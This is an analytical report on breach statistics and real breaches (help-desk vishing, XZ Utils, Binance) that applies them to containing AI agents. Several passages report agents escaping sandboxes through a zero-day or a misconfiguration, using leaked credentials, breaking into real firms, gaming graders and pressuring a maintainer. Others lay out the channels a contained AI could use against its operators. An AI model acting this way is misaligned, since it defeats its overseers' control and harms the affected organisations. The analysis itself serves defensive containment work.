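# Attacks on people versus attacks on software: what real breaches show and what they imply for containing AI

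## Attacks on people, attacks on software, and what it means to contain an AI

Some intruders get into an organisation's computers by deceiving an employee. Others exploit a flaw in software, log in with someone else's password, or find something the organisation left open. Security firms publish yearly counts of these routes, and one of the largest comes from the American telecoms company Verizon. The newest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). A breach here means an incident in which investigators confirmed that data reached someone with no right to it.

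AI developers have a related problem, but the party they worry about starts on the inside. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using software tools, and its developers limit what it can reach and affect while it works. These technical and organisational limits are its containment, and they do not always hold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems, as Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

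If most human intruders succeed by deceiving people, developers might expect a contained AI to do the same and focus on protecting the people around it. This argument assumes that most intruders do get in by deception, and that what works for a criminal outside a company also works best for a model inside one. Even the first assumption is less settled than it sounds. On the web page for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), Verizon writes that hackers "are shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems", but also that the most frequent causes of breaches still "heavily involve the human element". Both statements can be true, because "the human element" covers much more than tricking people.

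### Six channels

A channel is a route that an attacker or a contained AI uses to get past a boundary. Six channels recur in recent breaches and AI incidents.

- A software flaw. The attacker uses an exploit, which is a working attack on a defect in a program. If the program's maker did not yet know of the defect, it is a zero-day. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a zero-day in the service that supplied them with software packages.
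- A path left open by mistake. Nothing has to break. Anthropic's Claude models got online from tests that should have been sealed, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection live, as Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- A usable credential, meaning a password, token or key that belongs to someone else. One of the OpenAI agents found 14 working logins for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a public dataset.
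- A deceived person. Getting someone to do a thing that helps an attacker, by deception or pressure, is social engineering. It is phishing when it comes in writing and voice phishing when it comes by telephone. Criminal groups target company help desks in this way to get around the extra login checks that protect staff accounts, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review of cases by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant.
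- An insider, either a person who misuses legitimate access or one whom the organisation hired under false pretences. Mandiant's cases include North Korean IT workers, whose incidents ran for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed.
- Output that a trusted program outside later runs. The agent stays inside its limits and writes a file it has permission to write, and some program beyond the boundary then loads the file and acts on it. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found weaknesses of this kind in four widely used AI coding tools.

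A single intrusion can involve several of these in turn. The OpenAI agents needed a zero-day to get online, other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, and further flaws to spread inside it.

### Being targeted and making a mistake

A human-targeted compromise is a breach in which an attacker deceives, pressures, bribes or plants someone to exploit that person's access or authority. Human error is a mistake that nobody induced, such as a wrong network setting or a tired employee dismissing an alert. Both involve people, and much published commentary does not distinguish between them.

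Verizon codes its cases in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which separates social actions, errors and misuse. Government bodies use it too. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) defines the three categories. "Social" actions use deception, manipulation or intimidation to exploit people. "Error" covers anything someone did, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently. "Misuse" is the use of entrusted privileges for anything other than their intended purpose, and only trusted parties can commit it.

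Analysts merge the categories when they add up the codes. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), Verizon removed malicious insiders from its "human element" figure, reasoning that awareness training does nothing about them, but kept honest mistakes. This lowered the figure from 76% of breaches to 68%. Among the main components of the 2025 figure, as reproduced by the security company DomainTools, credential abuse was the largest, followed by social actions, with errors and people's contact with malware behind. So a human element in most breaches does not mean that most intruders trick someone. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* nonetheless lists social engineering and user error together under that heading and prescribes training for everything listed.

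Verizon's other headline number, its ranking of initial access vectors (the first steps by which intruders got in), covers only breaches that involved neither error nor misuse, so it leaves out mistakes and malicious insiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* notes that ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, has no entries for unintentional errors. Anyone who sorts incidents by ATT&CK alone will therefore miss those errors too.

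Vague wording blurs the distinction between attacks on people and attacks on software more than any formula does. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures", a phrase that covers both a deceived help-desk worker and an unpatched server. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* is about the AI incidents of 2026, and the humans in the title are engineers who built leaky test environments without anyone deceiving them.

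The two problems call for different remedies, and an organisation that treats both as proof that "people are the weak link" risks choosing the wrong defence. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about agents moving through the research network and advised that the test could go on. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Training staff to spot deception would not have helped in either case. A stricter rule about when staff may dismiss a warning might have, and Anthropic says it is now writing one. For the open internet connection, checking the settings before each test might have helped.

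### A rule for sorting cases

A case counts as human-targeted only if someone induced a person to act or placed a person inside the target. A technical compromise exploits a flaw in software or its configuration without inducing anyone to act. Cases involving stolen credentials are classified by how the attacker obtained them, if investigators know. Some borderline cases are classified as follows.

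| What happened | Code |
|---|---|
| A caller talks a help desk into resetting an employee's login | Human-targeted |
| An employee types a password into a fake page, and the intruder then logs in normally | Human-targeted |
| An intruder takes a key from a server by exploiting a flaw | Technical |
| An intruder finds a key that its owner posted publicly by accident | Credential abuse after a human error; not human-targeted |
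| An intruder logs in with a valid password of unknown source | Credential abuse, origin unknown |
| A wrong setting leaves a sealed test machine online, and an agent uses the connection | Technical, with a human error behind it |
| A worker gets a job under a false identity and copies data | Human-targeted |
| An employee with a grudge steals data unprompted | Insider misuse; not human-targeted |

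If attackers induced even one person in the chain to act, the whole case counts as human-targeted, even if every other step was an exploit. This rule raises the human-targeted count, but the "origin unknown" row lowers it, probably by more. In *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, published by SANS, a security training organisation, Lance Spitzner reports that Verizon's team attributes a huge share of credential theft to phishing but often cannot prove how the thieves got a particular login. Any count of human-targeted breaches is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

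Changes in how breaches are classified also affect the reported trends. TechTarget noted that Verizon's 2026 edition separated pretexting from credential misuse as a way in. Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented scenario, often over the phone. After a revision like that, a call that gives an intruder a valid login can be counted in a different category than the year before, even though attackers' methods haven't changed.

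### An agent at work

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The model proposes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the program and a few tools. Coding agents need a sandbox because they execute arbitrary code by design, as the chip maker NVIDIA points out. An agent has to run a fix to find out whether it works.

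To test the repair, the agent needs a software library from the internet. The company does not want the agent to browse freely, so it runs an internal service that fetches packages on request, and the sandbox can connect only to that service. Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress, and egress rules limit it. OpenAI's research environment worked roughly like this before July 2026, with stricter rules for some jobs than for others. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now asks its partners to use a stricter setup by default, in which the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model itself and the access keys are stored elsewhere.

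One engineer reads the agent's proposed change and approves it, another answers alerts at night, and an administrator can alter the egress rules or shut the agent down. All three are operators, meaning people who can change an AI's limits, approve its actions, answer alerts about it or stop it. An outsider is someone who has no role in running the AI but whom it can reach, such as the volunteer who maintains the library and reads a bug report the agent has posted.

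All six channels exist in this small scene. The package service may have a defect, or the administrator may have forgotten to switch on an egress rule. A key to the company's cloud account may be lying in the billing code. The agent might talk the engineer into approving something harmful, or an employee might decide to let it out for reasons of their own. And the agent might write a settings file that the engineer's own editor later obeys. (The agent itself resembles an insider, since the company gave it its access, but "insider" is best kept for people.)

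### How a contained AI differs from an intruder

An outside attacker must first get in, and initial access figures describe how that happens. An AI agent is already inside, with a command line, a place on the internal network and often a working credential or two. OpenAI, for example, had issued its agents a shared login for the package service. Criminals value a phished password largely because it gives them this kind of foothold. The agent still lacks a way out, or permission to do more, and figures on how criminals get in are only indirect evidence of how it might gain either.

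The motives also differ. Some of the deception counted in breach statistics is done, in Spitzner's words, "purely to steal money", as when someone sends a false invoice and an employee pays it. The employee is the target, and the attacker has no boundary to cross afterwards. The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to finish the tasks their testers had set, and invoice fraud would have been little help with that.

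Developers can record everything an agent does, while Mandiant's investigators often have incomplete records. Kutscher describes intruders who stay in a network for nearly 400 days while the victim deletes its logs after 90, so no trace of how they got in survives. Anthropic could go back over 141,006 test runs and find the six in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. But records only help if someone reads them, and Anthropic didn't find the earliest intrusion, from April, until late July. Until then, it had mostly run automated checks on a sample of transcripts after the fact.

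Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A human attacker working by hand could do little with those odds, but developers run these tests many thousands of times, so something very rare in a single run becomes likely over the whole series. Repetition probably favours attacks on software over attacks on people, because a flaw stays open until somebody repairs it, while an engineer who has repeatedly turned down the same odd request will mention it to a colleague. The advantage shrinks where a monitor ends the run at the first suspicious probe, as Anthropic's now does.

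The last difference, by contrast, favors the AI agent. A criminal has to invent a reason to call the help desk, but an agent that works beside an engineer every day already has a reason to talk to them, a history of useful answers, and a good idea of what the engineer approves without reading closely. Whether models would use this position is a separate question. During a training run in February 2026, Anthropic noticed a model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The company interpreted this as a habit carried over from training tasks that did mention one, and rolled the run back three days. This is far from manipulating a colleague, but it shows a model addressing whoever might be judging its work without being asked.

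### What each kind of evidence can show

Breach datasets show which routes worked for attackers who mostly wanted money, against the defences organisations had at the time. Verizon's dataset is broad, with almost a hundred contributors, but it largely omits failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A route may be common because it is easy or only because many criminals know it. Reports on single breaches skew towards spectacular cases, but they explain how the attack worked, including who had the authority, what the attacker told them and which check was missing.

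Red teams, the specialists an organisation pays to attack it, and phishing trials can both supply the missing number of attempted attacks. In a phishing trial, the tester knows how many people received the message and how many fell for it. The share who fall for it depends heavily on how convincing the message is.

Experiments with AI systems measure ability. A persuasion study can show that a model is able to mislead people when a researcher instructs it to, and a sandbox study can show that an agent is able to escape through a weakness the researchers planted. Developers can't infer from either result what the same model would do unasked.

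The 2026 incidents are the best available evidence for that, since nobody had told those agents to attack real companies. But the incidents are few, and their conditions were unusual, because the models were doing hacking exercises in automated runs with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to fool the programs that graded them, but found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". This is mildly reassuring, but an agent whose work goes to an automated grader has little to gain from winning people over. Its record is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant would behave if it talked all day with the administrator who sets its limits.

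## What breach statistics say about how attackers get in

There is far more evidence about human intruders than about AI agents, and much of it comes from two yearly reports, one from Verizon and one from Mandiant. Verizon's contributors include police forces, insurers and forensic firms, while Mandiant counts only intrusions that its own investigators worked on. Software exploits were the most common way in for 2025 in both reports, at 31% in Verizon's and 32% in Mandiant's. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the reports cover different victims and calculate their percentages from different bases.

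### The first step in Verizon's breaches

The 2026 edition covers 22,624 breaches from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon's analysts rank the ways in by the earliest attacker action they can determine. In 31% of cases, attackers first exploited a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing came first in 16%, credential abuse in 13% and pretexting in 6%. The other third or so began in some other way or in a way nobody could establish.

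These percentages are based on 20,023 breaches, excluding error and misuse cases. Subtracting the breaches in Verizon's categories for mistakes, misuse, and lost or stolen devices from the 22,624 leaves almost exactly that number. So Verizon probably kept the breaches whose first step is unknown, and if so, the published shares are too low for every named route. Among breaches that began in one of the four named ways, exploits account for 47%, and phishing and pretexting together account for 33%.

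Exploitation rose, but phishing had the same share as the year before and pretexting barely changed, so these numbers only half support Verizon's slogan about hackers turning from tricking people to exploiting systems. The drop was in credential abuse, which fell from 22% to 13%, partly because pretexting is now a separate category. Without that change, credential abuse would be at 16%.

Attackers also use stolen logins more often partway through an intrusion than at the start. They used one at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which it was the first step. Exploits, by contrast, occurred at some point in 32% of breaches and were the first step in 31%, so intruders who use an exploit nearly always begin with one. Because an AI agent starts on the inside, the 39% figure is arguably more relevant to it than the share of breaches that began with a stolen login.

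### Why exploitation rose

Verizon blames slow patching. Its analysts tracked the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. At least some of this is due to a heavier workload, because the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Extra effort seems to help little in the first week. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the flaws are still open, and that share has hardly changed since 2022.

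Most AI-assisted bug hunting came too late to be a cause. The data predate the "explosion" in this research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

The flaws that Mandiant's investigators met most often, by contrast, were zero-days in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could pull that average down a long way, but no patching schedule protects against a flaw that has no patch. The two accounts are compatible, since Verizon's review of the year estimates that attackers used 29% of CISA-listed flaws before public disclosure and the rest only afterward.

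Some of the breaches in the 31% required an attacker who could find a new flaw, but many others required only that the victim had not installed an update. This difference matters when applying the figure to a sandbox, because a developer can install updates before an agent starts work.

### What the human element covers

Verizon's 62% is the share of breaches in which, at any stage, someone fell for a deception, made an honest mistake, came into contact with malware, or had a credential that an attacker abused. It therefore doesn't measure how attackers first got in. Verizon calls this the "non-intentional human element contribution", which excludes malicious insiders, and considers the rise from 60% the year before too small to analyse.

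In the 2025 chart that DomainTools reproduces, credential abuse had a share of 32%, social actions 23%, errors 14% and contact with malware 7%. These add up to 76%, more than that year's total of 60%, because one breach can have several components.

The share of breaches that involved a social action at any point, 21% in the 2026 edition, is a better estimate of how many breaches targeted people than the 62%. It is a minimum, because it leaves out planted workers and phished passwords that investigators couldn't trace. Counting insiders would add little in Verizon's data. The misuse category holds 766 breaches, about 3% of the total, and the most common motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home.

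### Why 31% and 62% do not compete

One breach can count toward both figures. Suppose an intruder exploits an unpatched remote-access device, finds an employee's password on it, and uses that password to open the file server. The first step is an exploit, and the breach also has a human element because the intruder abused a credential. But nobody was tricked, and under the sorting rule used here the case is a technical compromise.

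The published figures don't reveal how many breaches are like this, but they do set limits. Let A be the breaches that began with an exploit and B those with a human element. By inclusion and exclusion,

overlap of A and B = A + B − (breaches in A or B or both).

If both percentages are shares of the same set of breaches, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 31% of breaches. It could be zero because 31% and 62% add up to less than 100%, and it cannot exceed 31% because that is the size of the smaller group.

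However, the 31% is a share of the 20,023 breaches without error or misuse, which makes about 6,200 cases. Those cases are 27% of all 22,624 breaches, the base used for the human element, so the upper limit is lower.

The real limit on the overlap is probably lower still, because a breach that began with phishing, pretexting or a stolen login did not begin with an exploit. Such breaches, together with Verizon's error cases, make up more than 60% of the human-element total, which leaves room for an overlap of at most 23% of all breaches. The share of exploit breaches that also had a human element could therefore be anywhere from none to most. Because the two categories can overlap, comparing the 62% of breaches that had a human element with the 31% that began with an exploit doesn't show whether people or exploits matter more.

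Verizon's third headline figure is easy to misread in the same way. Third parties had a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. This category covers suppliers whose carelessness let the attackers in, suppliers that stored the victim's data, and flaws in products that the victim bought and ran itself. Verizon counts most of its ordinary exploitation cases under that last heading. The 48% therefore overlaps with the 31% by design, and it describes who was involved more than how the attackers got in.

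### Mandiant's investigations

Kutscher draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during calendar 2025. Kutscher's percentages cover only cases in which investigators could identify how the attackers got in, whereas Verizon probably includes the unknown cases in its total. This is one reason to treat the near-identical exploit shares as partly a coincidence. Mandiant also counts an exploit only if the flaw is listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

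Mandiant's list has some categories that Verizon's lacks. "Prior compromise" means one group of intruders broke in and another took over the access. "Web compromise" covers infected websites, malicious adverts and poisoned search results. A dash in the table means the source does not list the route separately.

| First step | Verizon | Kutscher, all cases | Cloud cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
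| Exploit | 31% | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Voice phishing (for Verizon, pretexting) | 6% | 11% | 23% | – |
| Email phishing (for Verizon, all phishing) | 16% | 6% | 15% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% | – |
| Third-party compromise | – | 5% | 17% | – |
| Prior compromise | – | 10% | – | 30% |
| Web compromise | – | 8% | – | 10% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | – | – | – | 20% |
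| Other (for Verizon, also unknown) | about 34% | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Calls and emails together make up 17% of Mandiant's cases, and insiders make up another 6%. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers and a few were employees who had taken bribes, so nearly all of these cases also count as human-targeted compromise, which brings the share to about 23%. Some web compromises also depend on deception, such as a fake advert that persuades someone to install malware, while others infect visitors who have done nothing unusual. Counting all web compromises would raise the share to 31%. On either count, attacks through people were common but not a majority.

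The two reports differ on phishing. Verizon puts it at a steady 16%, while in Mandiant's cases email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 17%, then 14%, and then 6% in 2025. Part of the gap arises because Verizon's category includes text messages and Mandiant's does not. Mandiant also changed its categories for this edition to separate live conversation from one-way messages, which may have moved some cases between categories.

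Differences between the victims probably explain the rest of the gap. Kutscher credits better automated filters for the decline in email phishing, and organisations that hire a specialist firm like Mandiant are more likely than most to have good filters. Attackers seem to have responded by phoning people instead. Live conversation is much harder for automated controls to stop, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The decline is also uneven, with email phishing down to 5% of cases in the Americas but still at 12% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

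Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows most clearly how the two firms' mix of cases differs. It appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon reports that pretexting has become a more common way into ransomware and extortion attacks, but Mandiant doesn't list voice phishing separately among its ransomware vectors. This is probably because Mandiant reserves the term "ransomware" for intruders whose main goal is to encrypt data. Gangs that phone an employee, copy the data and threaten to publish it fall outside that definition and appear among the cloud cases instead.

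### Cloud intrusions

When intruders break into a company's cloud services, voice phishing becomes the most common route, at 23% of cases, and exploits drop to 6%. Voice phishing, email phishing and insiders, the routes that work through people, together account for about 52% of cloud cases, more than twice their share of all Mandiant's cases.

The way cloud services work may explain this. The provider runs and patches the software, so the customer has few servers of its own for an intruder to exploit. But anyone with a valid login or access token can reach the data from anywhere, so the intruder needs to get one, and an employee or help desk can often supply it. If this explanation is right, when software flaws are removed, more attackers target the people who can grant access rather than giving up.

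However, two or three criminal groups may account for much of the voice phishing. Kutscher names UNC3944, which overlaps with the gang known as Scattered Spider, and a long campaign in which one group made the calls and another later sent the extortion demands. (Google's analysts use "UNC" for a set of intrusions they cannot yet tie to a known group.) Each victim of a campaign counts separately, so if these few groups had preferred another method, voice phishing might not have come first.

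A handful of busy groups can explain why voice phishing ranks first in the cloud, but not why exploits rank so low. Without the voice-phishing cases, the exploit share of cloud intrusions would rise only from 6% to 8%. The count of third-party compromises has a similar weakness, because in one operation intruders stole access tokens from a single software supplier and used them against many of its customers. Excluding all third-party cases as well raises the exploit share to 10%, still less than a third of the overall figure.

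Some of that may come from how cases are classified. A case counts as a cloud compromise only if the intruder reached the victim's cloud environment. The category therefore excludes break-ins that ended on a company's own web server, and with them many of the systems on which exploits work best. This makes the comparison weaker evidence of how attackers react to a change in defences, since nobody observed the same attackers facing the same company before and after it moved to the cloud.

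Differences between industries also suggest, though less strongly, that what a defender has built affects which channel attackers choose. According to Verizon's summary, 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with exploits and 13% with phishing. In finance, the figures were 22% and 20%. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries, so this evidence too is only a hint.

### What attackers ask for and what they buy

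Two smaller datasets in Verizon's report are about attackers. The first covers 793 users whom Anthropic sanctioned between March 2025 and February 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. Anthropic classified the techniques these users had sought help with. Among the techniques for getting into a target, phishing was the most common at 44%, compared with 32% for exploitation.

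This reverses the order in the breach data, and the simplest explanation is that people also ask for help with attacks that never succeed. A language model is an obvious tool for writing a convincing email in a foreign language, so phishing would be prominent among the requests even if few of the emails worked. Anthropic also rated fewer than 1% of these users a high or critical risk. Verizon notes that phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed in several years, and suspects that better-written emails have not made attacks on organisations more successful. But the data would look the same if AI had helped attackers and filters had improved at the same pace.

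The second dataset consists of offers from initial access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others. Over four years, 44% of the connections on offer ran through a VPN, the software that lets employees reach the company network from outside. Ordinary accounts typically cost around $700 and administrator accounts about $1,300. Logins dominate this market because a broker can send a customer one in a single message.

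These sales complicate the breach statistics. Investigators see the buyer log in with a valid password, so they may code the breach as credential abuse even if the broker originally used an exploit or deceived an employee. Mandiant's "prior compromise" label covers some of these cases, but it doesn't show how the first group got in. In ransomware cases, the first group most often got in through a web compromise.

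Verizon also checked whether stolen logins came from earlier leaks. Among ransomware victims with a known credential leak in the preceding year, half had one within 95 days before the attack. Help Net Security describes this as a pipeline from password-stealing malware to ransomware. The pipeline exists, but the 95-day figure is weak evidence of how many attacks come through it. Small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, about one every seven weeks, so many of them would have had a leak in any 95-day period, even without an attack.

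### What the shares cannot show

The dataset includes more than 22,000 breaches, so random error is small, under one percentage point by Verizon's estimate. Biases in how cases reach the dataset are a bigger concern, and nobody can measure their size.

Mass campaigns are one source of bias. Attackers who find one flaw in a popular product can cause hundreds of breaches within weeks, and each victim is counted separately. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns for the 2026 edition, so some of the rise in exploitation from 20% to 31% may reflect that change. Some of this data comes from extortion gangs, which publish lists of victims to pressure them. The median gang received payment from only about 9% of the victims it listed, and Verizon suspects that a significant share of the entries are invented.

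Mandiant's clients are also a selected group, made up of organisations that noticed an intrusion, or heard of one, and brought in outside investigators. The resulting shares can be unstable. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, for example, exploits fell from 64% of cases in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Attackers there may have changed their methods that much in a year, but a modest number of cases or a single campaign in 2024 could produce the same drop.

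Both datasets miss intrusions that nobody detected. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker. Spies and employees who sell passwords have reason to stay hidden. When investigators do find a hidden intruder, the evidence of the first step is often gone. Intrusions whose first step is unknown are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of all intrusions, and it would be a mistake to spread them evenly over the known routes.

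The most serious limit for questions about AI is that a route's share depends on how often attackers try it as well as on how often it works:

share of a route = (attempts × success rate) ÷ (the same product, added up over all routes).

If criminals send a million phishing emails and one in 10,000 leads to a breach, phishing causes 100 breaches. If they also try an exploit a thousand times and one attempt in ten succeeds, the exploit causes 100 too. The two routes then account for equal shares of breaches, although each exploit attempt is a thousand times as likely to succeed. A route's share can also double because a kit for it went on sale, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

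Criminals usually lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, so they can send 10,000 emails and need only one to work. An AI agent inside a monitored sandbox may not get a second try after an operator reports something odd, so a route that criminals favor because it is cheap could suit the agent badly. Conversely, a route that is rare in the breach data because it takes scarce skill may be open to a model that has the skill.

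The data are also old by the standards of AI. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. In the Anthropic data, fewer than 2.5% of the techniques that attackers sought help with were rare, and 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools already used the median technique. Verizon's team added that this assessment might be out of date before they published it. They updated their chapter on software weaknesses in the spring of 2026, after new models proved good at finding flaws and writing exploits. Neither dataset includes the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, or any attack that used the models released since.

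## How people were used in particular breaches

Accounts of single breaches include details that statistics leave out, such as whom the attackers approached and why nobody else had to agree. In the best documented cases, attackers approached help-desk workers, office staff, recruiters, a volunteer programmer and an engineer who was looking for a new job. Most of these people could do something the attackers needed without anyone else's approval, such as resetting a login, approving an app or installing a program. A 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software is a useful comparison because the attackers got in without anyone's help.

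### Help desks and app approvals

Help-desk staff can reset passwords for employees who have lost access and change their settings for multi-factor authentication, the extra login check (often a code on a phone). Kutscher describes how UNC3944, the group linked to Scattered Spider, phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for both changes. One successful call could therefore remove both protections.

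The check of the caller's identity failed. Criminals can steal the personal details that some help desks use to identify callers, and Mandiant found groups using stolen personal data in later phone scams. Calling back on the number in the personnel file would have reached the real employee, who had not made the request.

In the first half of 2025 a different group, UNC6040, phoned ordinary staff and talked them into handing over login details and authorising an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate cloud app. These employees could not reset anyone's account, but they could connect a new app to their company's data, which was all the attackers needed. The victims later received extortion notes signed "ShinyHunters". If an administrator had needed to approve each new app, the callers would have had to deceive a second person, probably one with more reason to be suspicious.

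Both groups made ordinary requests. Help desks reset logins all day and staff connect apps for work, so a worker who refused such a request would nearly always be refusing a real colleague.

Some attackers trick people without talking to them. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page shows visitors a fake error message or a fake test that they are human, with instructions to run a command to get past it. Google's analysts identified dozens of groups using it in 2025. It works because most computer users can run programs on their own machines.

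### Workers hired under false names

North Korean IT workers deceive the people who hire them by applying with false or stolen identities, and their wages bring in money for the North Korean government. In 2025 Mandiant found them in finance, healthcare, hospitality and government, among other sectors. A hiring manager may have no access to sensitive systems, but once they hire someone, other staff give the new worker an account and whatever access the job requires, so the worker doesn't need to break in.

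Workers using false identities went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's investigations, and several lasted more than a year. The typical stay may be even longer, because Mandiant can only time workers who were eventually caught. But a worker who mainly wants a salary has little reason to do anything alarming, so the 122 days are better evidence of how long a false identity can last than of how long a company would take to notice theft.

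Companies usually have more than one check on hiring. A recruiter reads the application, several people interview the candidate, and an outside firm may look into the candidate's background. The extra checks add little if all of them start from the same stolen identity. Comparing the new employee's face with an official document in person would add more.

Mandiant also found criminals bribing contractors for passwords or other access, which led to data theft and attempted extortion. Identity checks don't help here, because the contractor is who the company thinks they are. A call back to the number on file would reach the bribed contractor, who would confirm the request. The damage depends on how much a single contractor can access.

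### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

An attacker can also earn a position of trust by doing the job well for a while. XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with nearly every Linux system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. He decided what went into each release and who else could publish one.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful fixes. In 2022 several other accounts complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Many researchers suspect that the same people ran all these accounts, though nobody has publicly identified them. Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. The February 2024 release contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held a particular key run commands on affected computers.

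The project's code was public, so in theory thousands of people could have caught this. But part of the malicious code was only in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, and nobody was routinely comparing those files with the public code. Debian, Fedora and others put the release into their test versions. In late March, before it reached their stable versions, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, which nobody had asked him to check.

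This case counts as an attack on a person because the attackers got to publish their malicious code by winning Collin's trust. That took more than two years of real work, and few human attackers can spend that long on one person. An AI agent could build a similar record through its ordinary work, and one agent pressured a maintainer in 2026.

### Engineers and an AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.34 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. In its initial report, Binance (2026) traces the preparations to June. An employee on the wallet team, whom the company calls Engineer A, wanted to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common installer for developer software. Security staff noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues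 were.

In September someone posing as a project director wrote to Engineer B through a genuine job site, where B's profile mentioned Binance. A supposed HR representative interviewed B by live video and, to win his trust, shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. B then had a second interview with the "CEO" of a company that did not exist. Near the end, the interviewer told B to download a coding assignment onto his work computer, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

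On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. On A's machine they found a token that let its holder deploy new software on company systems. Nine days later they used the token to reach the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets, and sent payments that bypassed the normal withdrawal process. Constantin (2026) notes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the FBI holds North Korea responsible, which North Korea denies.

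The attackers deceived B, but B's own access did not move the money. B could install software on a work computer, and the attackers used that computer to reach an AI tool, and through it, people with more useful access. A's token mattered most, and the attackers did not have to persuade A to use it. No second person had to approve the new software before it ran. The signing service then accepted requests that had not come through the withdrawal system. Binance says it found no evidence that anyone stole a wallet's private key. The attackers didn't need one because they could get the service to sign for them.

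What the attackers learned in June may have helped them choose whose machines to take over in October, but nobody has shown that the theft depended on it. Binance caught the June infection, and the fake recruiter could have found B from the job profile alone. Landymore (2026) therefore goes too far in blaming the June download in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI tool write software from plain-language requests.)

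Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the use of the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. It may be the first of that size, but Mandiant had already investigated malware called QUIETVAULT, which searches an infected machine for AI tools and uses them to look for developers' access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

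Binance is keeping some technical details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI tool contributed. The company has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool had more access than it should have. If so, the weakness resembles the one with A's token, in that anyone who took over one employee's computer also gained the access of everything connected to it.

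### How the Binance attack could have ended earlier

Binance had several chances to stop the theft after B's interview. Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would probably have protected B from the fake assignment even if B trusted the recruiter. Segal thinks B had no reliable way to spot the fake recruiter, because genuine coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run things. A ban on unapproved software would have the same effect but be more disruptive. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work.

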